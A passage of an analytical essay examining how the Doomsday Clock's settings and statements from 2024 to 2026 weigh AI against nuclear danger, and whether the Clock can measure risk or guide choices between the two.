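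But the same reasoning would imply, absurdly, that the board gives little weight to nuclear weapons. Russia's war in Ukraine had continued through 2023, and Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, had gone to war in Gaza after the attack of October 7. Bronson cited both conflicts at the news conference, according to Smithsonian Magazine, yet the board did not move the hand in response to either.

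The time also reflects the total danger, so it can stay the same when one part gets worse and another improves, or when several parts get worse but too little to move the Clock. Bronson told Reuters that leaving the Clock alone was "not an indication that the world is stable" and that AI and biological research were advancing faster than their safeguards (Dunham, 2024, *Atomic Scientists Keep 'Doomsday Clock' As Close To Midnight As Ever*).

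Until 2025, the smallest move in the Clock's history was ten seconds. If the board thought in January 2024 that AI had made the world slightly more dangerous, it had no precedent for a move small enough to reflect that. A year later it moved the hand by one second. AI might have been enough to justify a move in 2024 if the board had been willing to make one that small.

News reports from that week gave different reasons for the setting, so they do not establish how much weight the statement gave AI against nuclear weapons. Axios' *Doomsday Clock will stay at 90 seconds to midnight for second year* (2024) attributed the setting to climate change and the spread of nuclear arms. Smithsonian Magazine and Schmidt's *Doomsday Clock holds global disaster at 90 seconds to midnight* (2024) added advances in AI. Each reporter had to shorten a long statement and, rather than the board, chose what to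 keep.

### The small moves of 2025 and 2026

AI is perhaps more likely to have influenced the one-second move of 2025. The Bulletin wrote in that year's statement that there had been "no calamitous new developments" concerning nuclear weapons during 2024, although old problems had continued or grown. It also expected the dangers from AI to increase with each generation of models. But the board attributed the move to leaders' failure to deal with all the threats together, and climate records or bird flu could have contributed as much as AI.

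When the clock was set in 2026, three conflicts had involved nuclear powers and New START was about to expire. Bell told Reuters that on nuclear risks "nothing in 2025 trended in the right direction", according to The Weather Network's *Atomic scientists set 'Doomsday Clock' closer to midnight than ever*. These events could easily account for the clock's four-second move even without AI.

The Bulletin also publishes a timeline with a short explanation of every setting. Of the 12 entries from 2015 to 2026, four name both nuclear danger and climate change, and none mentions AI. This is weaker evidence that AI ranked lower than it seems, because the entries for 2024, 2025 and 2026 do not name any particular threat. Only the earlier entries can show a lower ranking, and they mostly describe years when few people outside the field were worried about AI.

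The small size of the clock's recent moves cannot show that AI adds little to the danger, because the board has never explained how it chooses the size of a move. The hand advanced 215 seconds between 2015 and 2026, and 210 of them came before 2024, when the board first put generative AI at the front of its technology section. A two-minute move was possible in 2015 only because five minutes were left, but the recent moves are much smaller even as a share of the time remaining. The 2015 move took away 40 percent of that time, and the 2026 move took away less than 5 percent.

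### Order and space

The main statements of 2018, 2025 and 2026 discuss nuclear weapons first and climate change second. In 2025 and 2026, AI follows biology. The table shows the number of paragraphs and approximate number of words on each subject, excluding introductions and recommendations. For 2018, when the statement had a different format, it covers only the opening summary. The AI figures include sentences about AI in paragraphs on other subjects, so a few words are counted twice.

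| Subject | 2018 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 6 short paragraphs, 180 words | 1 paragraph, 140 words | 2 paragraphs, 320 words |
| Climate change | 1 paragraph, 80 words | 1 paragraph, 120 words | 2 paragraphs, 210 words |
| Biology | None | 1 paragraph, 110 words | 2 paragraphs, 220 words |
| AI | None | Most of a paragraph shared with space weapons, and 2 sentences elsewhere, 110 words | 1 paragraph, and a sentence under biology, 160 words |

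The statements clearly give AI more weight relative to nuclear weapons than they did in 2018, but whether that weight rose or fell between 2025 and 2026 depends on how it is measured. AI got its own paragraph in 2026, which suggests a rise. But the board wrote about four-fifths as many words on AI as on nuclear weapons in 2025, and only half as many in 2026. At least one of these measures probably doesn't reflect how the board's view of AI changed.

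In 2026 the board had more nuclear events to report. The space a subject gets also depends on how much explanation it needs. The board spent about 110 words on mirror life in the 2026 main statement, nearly as many as in the whole AI paragraph, because few readers would have heard of it. In the full PDF of that year's statement, the sections on nuclear weapons, climate, biology and disruptive technologies each fill two pages, which looks like a layout decision rather than a judgment that the four dangers are equal.

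Four of the nine paragraphs in the 2026 statement's technology section are about AI. Two more are about false information and also mention AI, and the other three cover cuts to American science, military competition in space, and missile defense. The section's heading named AI in 2024 but mentioned only disruptive technologies in 2025 and 2026. The section still began with AI in both of those years, so the change in heading was not a demotion.

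The order of the less prominent threats is not reliable either. The Bulletin's press release *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (Dombovari, 2025) listed AI third in its opening summary, ahead of infectious diseases, but put biological threats ahead of AI a few lines later. The 2026 press release (Starkey, 2026) put AI before biosecurity, while the statement issued the same day discussed biology before AI. Nuclear weapons come first much more consistently, though this may be partly habit, since the Clock began as a nuclear warning.

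Mecklin edited all three statements. The Bulletin has since announced a new editor in chief, Sharon Weinberger, on its *What's new at the Bulletin* page, so a different layout in January 2027 might reflect her taste more than any change in the board's opinion.

### What the board asks governments to do

AI is more prominent in the recommendations than in the reasons for moving the hand. All ten proposals in 2007 concerned nuclear weapons, materials or power. Of the ten in 2018, six concerned nuclear weapons or confrontations between nuclear powers, two climate change and one false information. The remaining proposal was for countries to create institutions to deal with catastrophic misuses of new technologies, particularly autonomous weapons and synthetic biology. In 2026 the Bulletin listed four sets of actions, two of which mentioned AI.

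Counting two of the four items as AI items overstates AI's share. Half of the item on AI and biological threats is about mirror life. The item on guidelines for military AI places particular emphasis on nuclear command and control, so it is as much about nuclear weapons as about AI. The item on nuclear weapons contains three separate requests: talks on limiting arsenals, restraint in missile defense and no explosive testing.

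Neither AI proposal would limit the development of more capable models. The board did not ask for tests before companies release a model, or for any power to stop a release. It criticized the Trump administration for revoking an executive order on AI safety but did not ask for a replacement. In the longer technology section, it called for "appropriate governance" of AI and social media, mainly to protect the information people rely on. The 2018 proposal for new institutions was vaguer but broader, since it could have covered dangers unrelated to weapons or disease.

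In 2026 the board asked the world to take "all feasible steps" to prevent the creation of mirror life, so it was willing to oppose a technology outright when it thought the danger was great enough and the benefits small. AI is a harder case because hundreds of millions of people already use it and it has legitimate uses in medicine and science. The board may also have thought that governments would ignore a request to limit AI. Or it may have been following its earlier argument that AI needs a device or a human decision to do physical harm, in which case it makes sense to guard the weapons and laboratories first.

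The board's recommendations are better evidence of how it thinks AI could cause a catastrophe than of how likely it thinks one is. People often propose more measures against a smaller danger if they know how to reduce it. The nuclear section of the 2026 statement ends with precise requests, such as a data exchange between the United States and Russia and continued observance of New START's central limits. Diplomats have worked on such measures for more than half a century. The board had no comparable body of treaties to draw on for AI, and in 2025 it wrote that the first challenge would be agreeing on which areas any rules should cover.

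### Who sits on the board

Specialists set the time by judgment, so their specialties might affect it. The table sorts members by main field, using biographies the Bulletin published on its website in April 2024 and in the 2018 and 2026 statements. It leaves out David Kuhlman, who belonged to the board in 2026 as chair of the Governing Board but does not set the Clock.

| Main field | January 2018 | April 2024 | January 2026 |
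|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, materials and policy | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Climate and energy | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Biology and public health | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| AI research | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity and military technology | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 18 | 16 |

Some members could go in another row. Steve Fetter, for example, counts here as a nuclear specialist but also led the environment and energy division of the White House science office. Holz, who counts under "other", is an astrophysicist who runs a laboratory on existential risk. Moving one or two people would not change the main result that nuclear specialists were the largest group in January 2026 and only one member was an AI researcher.

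That member is Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who studies how people and AI systems form abstractions and analogies. She was not on the board in 2025, so it had no AI researcher among its members when it called the existential threat from language models "highly speculative" that year, although Herbert Lin had worked on military uses of AI. The board also had access to outside advice, including from Eric Horvitz, an AI researcher at Microsoft who had joined the Board of Sponsors in 2017, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meet our new board members* (2017).

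Whether adding AI researchers would lead the Bulletin to give AI more weight depends on which ones it chooses. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, Mitchell argued against the proposition that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Other prominent AI researchers think it does.

Recent appointments have strengthened the board's nuclear expertise. Manpreet Sethi, who heads a program on nuclear issues at a think tank in New Delhi, joined in July 2024 (Starkey, 2024). The Bulletin's *Jill Hruby joins the Science and Security Board* announced Hruby's appointment in July 2025. She had run the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for American nuclear warheads, after 34 years at Sandia National Laboratories. Bell compared her to a "number one draft pick" in the nuclear field.

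In June 2026 the Bulletin appointed two people who work on both AI and nuclear weapons, as it announced in *Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin's Science and Security Board*. Lewis is a scholar known for studying secretive nuclear arsenals through satellite images and other public information. He also serves on the AI company Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models. Lin previously served on the board from 2016 to 2025. If nobody has left since January, the board will have 18 voting members when it next sets the Clock.

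Lewis's role at Anthropic gives the board knowledge it would otherwise lack, since outsiders rarely see a model's most worrying test results. It also creates a possible conflict of interest, because the board may have to judge his company's products and ask governments to regulate them. His role could make him more lenient toward AI companies, or more worried about AI, since people who look for dangerous abilities tend to find some. He is one of many board members, and the Bulletin disclosed the connection when it appointed him.

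### Nuclear expertise or better evidence?

The statements may put nuclear weapons first because the board is full of nuclear specialists, who notice changes in their own field and know what to say about them. A competing explanation is that the nuclear danger is better established. The warheads exist, the United States has used nuclear weapons on two cities, and historians have documented several false alarms. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI could destroy civilization, though some experts estimate a substantial chance that it will.

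The board's history supports the second explanation. In January 2018 the board had as many climate specialists as nuclear specialists, yet it judged the greatest risks to be nuclear. The numbers were equal again in April 2024, a few months after another statement in which nuclear danger was prominent. If members mainly promoted their own subjects, climate change should have received more weight in those years. This test is imperfect because the Bulletin's long history with nuclear weapons could influence every member, including the climate specialists.

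It also doesn't directly concern AI, and the board had no AI researcher at either date. A climate scientist who thinks the board underrates warming can argue the point at its November meeting, but until about 2025 nobody on the board could do the same for AI from experience of building or studying the models. Bronson told Esquire Singapore that comparing such different risks requires having "all the experts available to debate them", which is possible only for subjects whose experts are present.

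The board's makeup might explain how much weight the statements give each danger, but it is also partly a result of that weight, because the Bulletin chooses specialists in the dangers it already takes seriously. It would naturally recruit more nuclear experts while arms control was collapsing, and it recruited an AI researcher once AI had become a major subject. The number of nuclear specialists is therefore not independent proof of bias.

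Better evidence probably explains most of the ranking. Expertise may do more to explain why the board writes about AI largely through its effects on nuclear weapons, biology and public information, which are the fields its members know. A board with several specialists in AI misalignment might still put nuclear war first, but it probably wouldn't publish a technology section that never mentions misalignment, or recommendations that don't address the models themselves.

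The 2026 appointments may reinforce this approach. In October, Slovic and Lin argued in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that existing AI could help cause a nuclear war by speeding up escalation, flooding leaders with information and amplifying their mental blind spots. Their argument makes AI more important without making nuclear weapons less so. In September, Holz likewise warned at a press conference in Seoul that AI could make nuclear security harder to predict in a crisis, according to The Korea Times' *The Bulletin warns of global risks after Miwon Peace Prize win* (2026).

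Holz has also gone further in an American interview, calling AI an "extremely urgent threat" and comparing its power to that of the atom in the 1940s, as reported in 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), a Chinese news article. He chairs the board but does not decide the time alone. If his colleagues agree with him, the clearest sign in January 2027 would be an explicit statement that AI had helped to move the hand, however far it moves.

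## Whether the Clock measures risk

The Clock is a fair record of whether a group of experts thinks the world has become more dangerous. As a measure of how dangerous the world is, it does badly on most of the tests its critics have proposed, and people who speak for the Bulletin have accepted much of the criticism. But others still treat the time as a quantity. Benios (2007), in *Data Points, April 2007*, wrote in *Scientific American* that the Clock represented "the increasing likelihood of global catastrophe". Johnson, the head of a disarmament group, went further in *Tick Tock Goes the Doomsday Clock*, writing of a "scientific probability" until the magazine Inkstick corrected the article.

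### The Cuban missile crisis

In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the Clock does not follow any objective indicator of security. He noted that it stood farther from midnight in 1962 (seven minutes), the year of the Cuban missile crisis, than in the "far calmer 2007" (five minutes).

In *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off*, Chivers (2020) describes how close the Cuban missile crisis came to war. The US Navy dropped warning charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain wanted to fire the torpedo, and his political officer agreed. On the group's other three submarines, the agreement of those two officers would have been enough, but the group's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard and talked them out of it. President Kennedy, who did not know about Arkhipov, later put the odds of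 all-out war at between one in three and even.

The usual defense is that the Clock records lasting conditions, as Rabinowitch said he intended. Chivers, though a critic, accepts that the Cuban missile crisis began and ended within days, too quickly for the Bulletin to reset the hand. But the Bulletin's contributors knew the danger was extreme. In a guest editorial for the magazine, which he began on a plane to Washington on October 24, 1962, the chemist Harrison Brown wrote, "Midnight is upon us," according to a Guardian report excerpted in Slashdot's *Doomsday Clock Panel To Set Risk of Global Catastrophe*. The hand stayed at seven minutes to midnight until 1963, when Rabinowitch moved it five minutes further from midnight because the superpowers had signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

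This defense explains why the hand didn't move, but it also implies that the Clock can't show the chance of catastrophe. If Kennedy's odds were anywhere near right, much of the chance of nuclear war in the early 1960s fell within two weeks that the Clock leaves out. At most, the Clock shows the conditions that make such weeks likely. Even by that standard, a setting of seven minutes to midnight seems too optimistic, because a rivalry that could produce the crisis in October was presumably already dangerous in September.

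*Five to* (2007), a post on the history blog Airminded, raises a related problem that the defense doesn't answer. It points out that, judging by the Clock, the 1960s were the sanest period before the 1990s. Yet the Soviet Union had very few strategic warheads in the 1950s, when the Clock stood at two or three minutes to midnight, and a serious two-way nuclear war became possible only in the following decade. A growing arsenal is clearly a lasting condition, but Rabinowitch seems to have given more weight to signs that the superpowers were learning to manage their weapons, such as the test ban. It is reasonable to track how well they manage their weapons, but that can improve while the damage a war would do gets much worse.

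The Bulletin published a rebuttal of Pinker by Chivian (2018), who co-founded a physicians' group that won the Nobel Peace Prize for its work against nuclear war. Chivian did not mention 1962, but wrote that Pinker knew almost nothing about nuclear weapons and that a Pacific islander losing land to the sea would find Pinker's optimism hard to accept.

The board's decisions since 2017 only partly fit the idea that the Clock reflects lasting conditions. In January 2017 it moved the hand by half a minute instead of a whole one because Donald Trump had been president for only a few days, according to an essay reposted on Democratic Underground. That caution was in Rabinowitch's spirit. A year later, after North Korea's tests and an exchange of threats with Washington, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the hand again "because of the extraordinary danger of the current moment". That phrase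 is hard to reconcile with a Clock that ignores passing crises. The Federalist's *Retire the Doomsday Clock* (2016) had called the Clock "events-driven political hypochondria", a description that fits 2018 better than January 2016, when the board did not move the hand.

Trump and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, met in June 2018 and the threats died down. In January 2019 the board kept the Clock at two minutes and called the situation a "new abnormal". The board had lasting reasons not to move the Clock back, including the American withdrawal from the nuclear agreement with Iran. The 2020 move, which followed the end of a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, also fits the defense well. The war in Ukraine was nearly a year old when the board responded to it in 2023. Still, if the board can move the Clock forward after a frightening year but does not move it back when that year's dangers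 pass, the Clock will drift toward midnight even when bad years and better ones alternate.

### The missing method

Alex Barasch complained in *Slate* in January 2018 that the Bulletin neither explained how it arrived at the time nor tried to quantify it. Ball (2023), in *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock*, asked where the formal methodology was and whether anyone had peer-reviewed it. In his view, the name "Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists" gives the Clock a scientific authority it has not earned. The Globe Post (2020) also objected to an "opaque methodology", though it wrongly attributed the setting to the Elders, a group of former world leaders who took part in that year's announcement.

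Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who then chaired the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, had answered this kind of criticism in The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?*, an interview about the 2018 setting. He said that the number on which the discussions converge is "frankly arbitrary", but he defended the Clock as an analogy, like those he used to explain dark energy. Two years later Mary Robinson, the former Irish president who chaired the Elders, called the Clock "a metaphor backed by rigorous scientific scrutiny", as quoted in Soch (2020), *100 seconds to doomsday or a vaccination against wokeness*. On Krauss's account, even if scientists scrutinize the evidence rigorously, that scrutiny does not determine whether they set the Clock at 100 seconds or 110.

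Structured expert judgment is a more formal way of using expert opinion. Each member of a panel separately estimates a quantity and gives a range that he or she is 90 percent sure contains the true value. The experts also answer calibration questions, whose answers only the analysts know. An expert whose 90 percent ranges contain the true value only half the time is overconfident and gets a low score. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be right by making the range wide enough. Analysts can then give more weight to the experts who scored well. *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types* used this method to estimate which foods make people ill in three African countries.

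*Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a medical study, lists nuclear safety and climate change among the fields that have used structured expert judgement. The study contrasts this method with committees, which try to remove uncertainty by "forcing agreement" between their members. The Science and Security Board is such a committee, as was its predecessor. In *A new era* (1991), the editorial that announced the move to 17 minutes, the Bulletin's directors acknowledged that board members and sponsors had held divergent views before reaching a consensus, but did not say how far apart those views were.

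The spread of a board's estimates matters as well as the average. Suppose every member of one board puts the chance of catastrophe over some period at 5 percent, while half the members of another say 1 percent and the other half say 9. Both boards average 5 percent and might set the Clock to the same time, but the second knows much less about the danger, or has members who know something their colleagues do not. The Bulletin's board may be closer to the second case on AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, considers it effectively zero.

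Those figures depend on personal judgment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, so each estimate reflects one person's view of how fast the technology will develop and how hard it will be to control. Pinker himself has written that a probability for a rare catastrophe is essentially a measure of the assessor's subjective confidence. If so, replacing 85 seconds with 8 percent would only make the Clock look more scientific.

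Very low estimates have a further weakness, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out using safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. An expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of a disaster X, given an argument A, is

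P(X) = P(X if A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X if A is flawed) × P(A is flawed).

Suppose a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation is wrong, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The possibility of error alone then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Likewise, people who put the risk from AI at effectively zero have to be almost certain that their argument contains no mistake, or that the risk would still be very low if it did.

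Structured judgment would not give the Bulletin a reliable probability of doomsday, and nobody could score a forecast of the end of civilization afterward. The Bulletin could score board members on smaller questions, such as whether any country will test a nuclear weapon within a year, although skill at forecasting tests might not extend to forecasting wars. Still, separate estimates would show readers where the board agrees and where it is guessing, which they can't see from a single clock time.

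### Why 85 seconds is not twelve times the risk

The Clock stood at 17 minutes (1,020 seconds) to midnight in 1991 and at 85 seconds in 2026. The 1991 setting was 12 times as far from midnight, but whether humanity was also 12 times as safe depends on what kind of scale the Clock uses.

An ordinal scale only ranks things. A runner who finishes second in a race is faster than one who finishes fourth, but not necessarily twice as fast. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero and equal units, so it makes sense to say that one thing weighs twice as much as another. Seconds are a ratio scale for time, but the Doomsday Clock's seconds would be one for risk only if the Bulletin had a rule for converting between seconds and risk, and it has none. The table applies three invented rules to the same two settings, where *m* is the number of minutes to midnight.

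| Invented rule for the risk, in percent | 17 minutes (1991) | 85 seconds (2026) | 2026 risk divided by 1991 risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ÷ *m* | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 20 − *m* | 3 | 18.6 | 6.2 |
| 30 − *m* | 13 | 28.6 | 2.2 |

Under all three rules, less time means more risk, and nothing the Bulletin has published supports one over the others. The rule that gives the tempting answer of 12 also produces an impossible risk of more than 100 percent when the Clock is set to less than about ten seconds to midnight.

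Krauss told The New Republic that people should look at the direction of the hand and ignore its position. He said the difference between two minutes and two minutes and ten seconds was not significant. By that standard, the moves of one second in 2025 and four seconds in 2026 show that the board thought things had got worse, but not by how much. Yet in the same answer Krauss said it was significant that the Clock was as close to midnight as it had ever been, which is a claim about position. The Bulletin's claim that 85 seconds is the closest ever is also about position.

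The direction of the Clock's moves is enough to support some long comparisons. Every move since 2010 has been toward midnight, so anyone who accepts each of the board's judgments should also accept that 2026 is more dangerous than 2010. Direction alone cannot rank 2026 against 1953, because the hand moved both ways in between. That ranking depends on the sizes of the moves, so if the sizes are arbitrary, 2026's record as the closest setting to midnight is arbitrary too.

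### Running out of room

According to the 1991 editorial, the Clock "was designed with a 15-minute range". The move to 17 minutes therefore put the hand outside that range. John Simpson, one of the Bulletin's founders, recalled that nobody had expected to need a longer scale in their lifetimes.

On a 15-minute scale, the hand has covered nearly the whole range, which answers one of Ball's complaints. He wrote that a clock that has never stood earlier than 17 minutes to midnight is like a risk scale of 1 to 100 that never drops below 99. That is about right for a 24-hour clock, since 17 minutes is a little over 1 percent of a day. His mistake is easy to make, because most people who see a picture of the Clock have no way of knowing that only a quarter of the dial is used.

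The lack of room near midnight is now the more serious problem. From 2017 the board moved the hand by 30 seconds twice, then by 20, 10, 1 and 4. Krauss acknowledged that "the real estate is shrinking" and said that further bad years would probably bring smaller steps, because people want some time to remain between now and doomsday. If he was right, the size of a move depends partly on how much time is left on the Clock, and not only on world events.

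The Clock therefore has less room to move for threats added later. In 2007, when the Bulletin first counted climate change, the Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight and the directors could move it by two. When generative AI first led the technology section in 2024, only 90 seconds were left. Rabinowitch moved the Clock four minutes in response to the first Soviet atomic test, and the same move today would pass midnight by more than two and a half minutes.

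The board could use proportions instead. The 1949 move cut the remaining time by four-sevenths, and the same cut from 85 seconds would leave about 36. A second equally serious development would leave about 16 seconds and a third about 7, so each would move the Clock less than the one before. If the board instead moved the Clock four seconds closer every year, it would reach one second to midnight in 21 years. If it took away 5 percent of the remaining time each year, the Clock would never reach midnight, but after 20 years it would stand at about 30 seconds and be moving about one and a half seconds a year. *Nuclear threats?* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) predicted that a clock counting in milliseconds might seem farcical.

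If there were good news, the board could move the hand back, which would leave more room to move it forward later. Without good news, a large new danger from AI could move the Clock by only a few seconds, and a reader could not distinguish that from the effect of an ordinary bad year.

### Before and after 2007

Even a perfect scale would give misleading comparisons between years if the dangers it measured changed. In a hypothetical example, nuclear danger scores 10 in one year and 6 two decades later. If the Bulletin then starts to count climate danger, which scores 5, the total is 11 and the hand moves closer to midnight, although nuclear danger has fallen by 40 percent.

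The Clock's two-minute move in 2007 may have come partly from a change in what the Clock covers. North Korea's nuclear test and the inclusion of climate change both contributed, and the directors did not explain how much was due to each. Because warming had already been under way for decades, any part of the move that came from including it reflected a change in the Clock rather than in the world.

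*Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock*, a National Interest article responding to the 2015 setting, quotes the nuclear policy analyst Stephen Schwartz, who concluded that adding climate change made it "impossible to make comparisons of any clock settings pre-2007". The article compares the 2015 setting of three minutes to midnight with the same setting in the mid-1980s, when the world had roughly 60,000 nuclear weapons and the superpowers had come close to war several times. It argues that nobody could seriously think the overall nuclear danger was greater in 2015 than in the 1960s and 1970s, when the Clock stood between 7 and 12 minutes.

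Bronson reads the Clock broadly, as a warning about any technology with which people might destroy themselves. That reading keeps the Clock's purpose consistent, but it doesn't make the earlier settings comparable with later ones. Economists handle a similar problem when a new product enters a price index by calculating the index with and without it for an overlapping period. The Bulletin could have published both a nuclear-only time and a combined time for 2007, or estimated what the earlier settings would have been with climate change included, but it did neither.

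Adjusting for the change in what the Clock covers is even harder with AI, because the change has no specific date. The board gave AI a larger role in its assessments over about a decade and never announced that the Clock now included it. A comparison between 2014 and 2026 therefore reflects both changes in the world and changes in what the Clock covers, and the share due to each is unknown.

### The charge of political bias

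Most of the critics who accuse the Bulletin of bias are American conservatives. Anton (2010), who had worked on national security in George W. Bush's administration, wrote in *Doomsday Clock is an inapt tool to measure security* that the only reliable thing about the Clock was its partisanship. He argued that it measured whether the Bulletin's editors approved of a government's commitment to arms control. His best evidence was the Bulletin's response to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defenses against nuclear missiles. The Bulletin moved the hand back two minutes when the United States signed the treaty in 1972 and forward two minutes in 2002, when the country was withdrawing to develop defenses that Anton thought might save American lives.

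He was also wrong to claim that the Clock took almost no account of nuclear terrorism. The Bulletin gave terrorists' efforts to obtain nuclear weapons as one of its reasons for the same move in 2002.

Later critics have made broader accusations. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Doomsday Clock Is Wrong* (2020) blamed an "overwhelmingly liberal interpretation of world events" that cast the United States as the main source of instability. The Dispatch's *Threat Level Midnight Forever*, on the 2023 setting, described the board's conclusions as political judgments based on political priors, and asked how people would treat the Clock if political scientists published it. After the 2026 setting, PJ Media's *The Doomsday Clock and the Politics of Manufactured Panic* (2026) compared the Clock to a smoke alarm installed too close to the oven. The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running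 on Politics, Not Science* (2026), also published after that setting, called the Clock a performance serving a progressive story about "crisis and control".

The history of the Clock suggests that the Bulletin does not simply favor Democrats. Six of the Clock's eight moves away from midnight came under Republican presidents: one under Eisenhower, two under Nixon, one under Reagan and two under George H. W. Bush, including the largest of all. The three largest moves toward midnight came under the Democrats Truman, Johnson and Clinton, and the board also moved the Clock toward midnight twice under Barack Obama. This count is crude, since presidents do not control most of what happens in the world. The emphasis on Russia in 2023 also counts against plain partisanship. Even The American Spectator noted that the Bulletin warned about Russia and China as well as the United States in its 2026 statement.

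The charge that the board overvalues arms control is better supported. Keith Payne, a nuclear strategist, argued in *National Review* in January 2010 that the Clock gave too much weight to "developments in the areas of nuclear testing and formal arms control". Five of the eight backward moves followed an arms control treaty. A sixth, of one minute, came the week Payne was writing, while the United States and Russia were still negotiating a treaty. Scientific American's *Making Good Time* attributed the optimism to Obama's plans to eliminate nuclear weapons and curb climate change. Plans are a weak reason to announce that the world has become safer, and the board moved the hand forward a minute two years later.

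Treaties have not always stopped the competition they were meant to control. In 1974, two years after the first major agreement on strategic arms, the Bulletin moved the Clock closer to midnight, partly because both superpowers were improving missiles that carried several warheads each. But Pinker, a critic of the Clock, says the world has cut its nuclear arsenals by 85 percent, and he recommends further verified reductions. Agreements contributed to those cuts. Payne's objection therefore warns against assuming that a signed treaty reduces risk, but it does not justify ignoring arms control.

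Krauss defended the Bulletin by saying that warning the public is "a political question" as well as a scientific one, and that scientists have a responsibility to take part. He added that the dangers are political problems, which people can solve if they have the will. This is a good reason for scientists to speak out, but in giving it Krauss also concedes The Dispatch's main point, because whether missile defense protects people or provokes an arms race is partly a political judgment that knowing how a bomb works does not settle. The board now includes policy specialists qualified to make such judgments, but other qualified people disagree with them, and the time on the Clock shows only the view that prevailed.

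Payne's warning will apply to AI once governments start making agreements about it. If the board moved the hand back only because the American and Chinese leaders have promised to keep AI under human control, it would be counting a safeguard that has only been announced.

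## Whether the Clock can guide a choice between AI and nuclear risk

Even a poor measure of risk can help people decide what to do. *Doomsday Clock moves closer to midnight* (Sandberg, 2015) argued that information about a danger is valuable to the extent that it helps people reduce the danger. By that standard, the time on the Clock is almost useless to anyone choosing between work on AI risk and work on nuclear risk, such as a foundation with a grant to award or a government with a few skilled negotiators to assign. The board's statement is more useful, but it leaves out most of the information they need.

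### What the choice requires

Someone choosing between two threats needs to know four things about each: how likely it is to cause a catastrophe over some period, how bad the catastrophe would be, how much additional effort would reduce the risk, and how much effort the threat already gets. Existing effort matters because the first people to work on a problem usually take the cheapest and most effective measures. The next million dollars may therefore do more against a neglected threat than against a larger one that thousands of people already work on. For any given sum, the benefit is

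fall in the chance of catastrophe × harm the catastrophe would do.

The time on the Clock does not provide the information needed to decide whether to prioritize AI or nuclear risk. No rule converts seconds into a probability, and the Bulletin has never defined how much harm midnight represents. A single time also cannot show what an arms control agreement or a safety test for AI models would achieve, or how many people are already working on them.

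The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2026 statement gives some information about the likelihood of each danger, its possible harm, the actions that could reduce it and existing efforts, but not in a form that allows a comparison. The board described how each danger had changed over the past year but gave no probabilities. It described the possible harm from mirror life in some detail and the possible harm from AI much less clearly. It recommended actions without estimating how much any of them would reduce the risk. On existing efforts, it mostly reported where governments had retreated, as on arms control, AI safety and climate policy. This is useful because restoring a measure that worked may be easier than inventing a new one, but the board reported such retreats for nearly every threat, so they do not show which threat to address first.

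Mecklin told Salon that nuclear danger lacked effective activists, whereas climate change had become a movement. He also thought some measures would be easy, because governments could notify each other of military activity or keep to the old limits on their arsenals without a new treaty. In 1991 and 1992, he said, American and Russian leaders took thousands of weapons out of service without long negotiations. These measures need little money, but they depend on leaders who want them. If the present leaders don't, a foundation that spends more on nuclear diplomacy may achieve little, however great the danger.

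Spending figures can also mislead. Salon cites an estimate by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons that the nine nuclear powers spent $119 billion on their nuclear weapons in 2025. Mecklin contrasts such sums with the tiny budgets of the weapons' opponents, and the contrast suggests that the problem is neglected. But someone who believes that nuclear weapons deter war would count part of the $119 billion as spending on preventing war.

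### Two worlds with the same clock time

The table gives invented yearly chances of a catastrophe in two imaginary worlds.

| Invented yearly risk | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| AI | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Rough total | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Adding the risks slightly overstates the total, because both catastrophes could happen in the same year. If they are independent, the exact total still rounds to 1.20 percent in both worlds. A board that knew these figures and set the Clock by the total would choose the same time for both worlds.

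Suppose that a billion dollars would remove a tenth of either risk, and that the two catastrophes would be equally bad. In world A, a government would lower the yearly risk by 0.10 percentage points if it spent the money on reducing nuclear risk and by 0.02 points if it spent it on reducing AI risk. In world B, the reductions would be 0.04 points for nuclear risk and 0.08 points for AI risk. The government should spend the money on nuclear risk in world A and on AI risk in world B, but it could not learn from the Clock which world it was in.

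Publishing a separate time for each threat would help, but it would not be enough to decide between them. Suppose that in world A governments have already taken the easy nuclear measures, so that another billion dollars would remove only a hundredth of the nuclear risk, or 0.01 points. The same money would still remove a tenth of the AI risk, or 0.02 points. It would then be better spent on AI, even though a nuclear catastrophe is five times as likely as an AI catastrophe.

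Severity can also change the answer. If a nuclear war would kill half of humanity and an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, each point of AI risk should count at least twice as much as a point of nuclear risk. Some people would give AI risk far more weight than that, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing.

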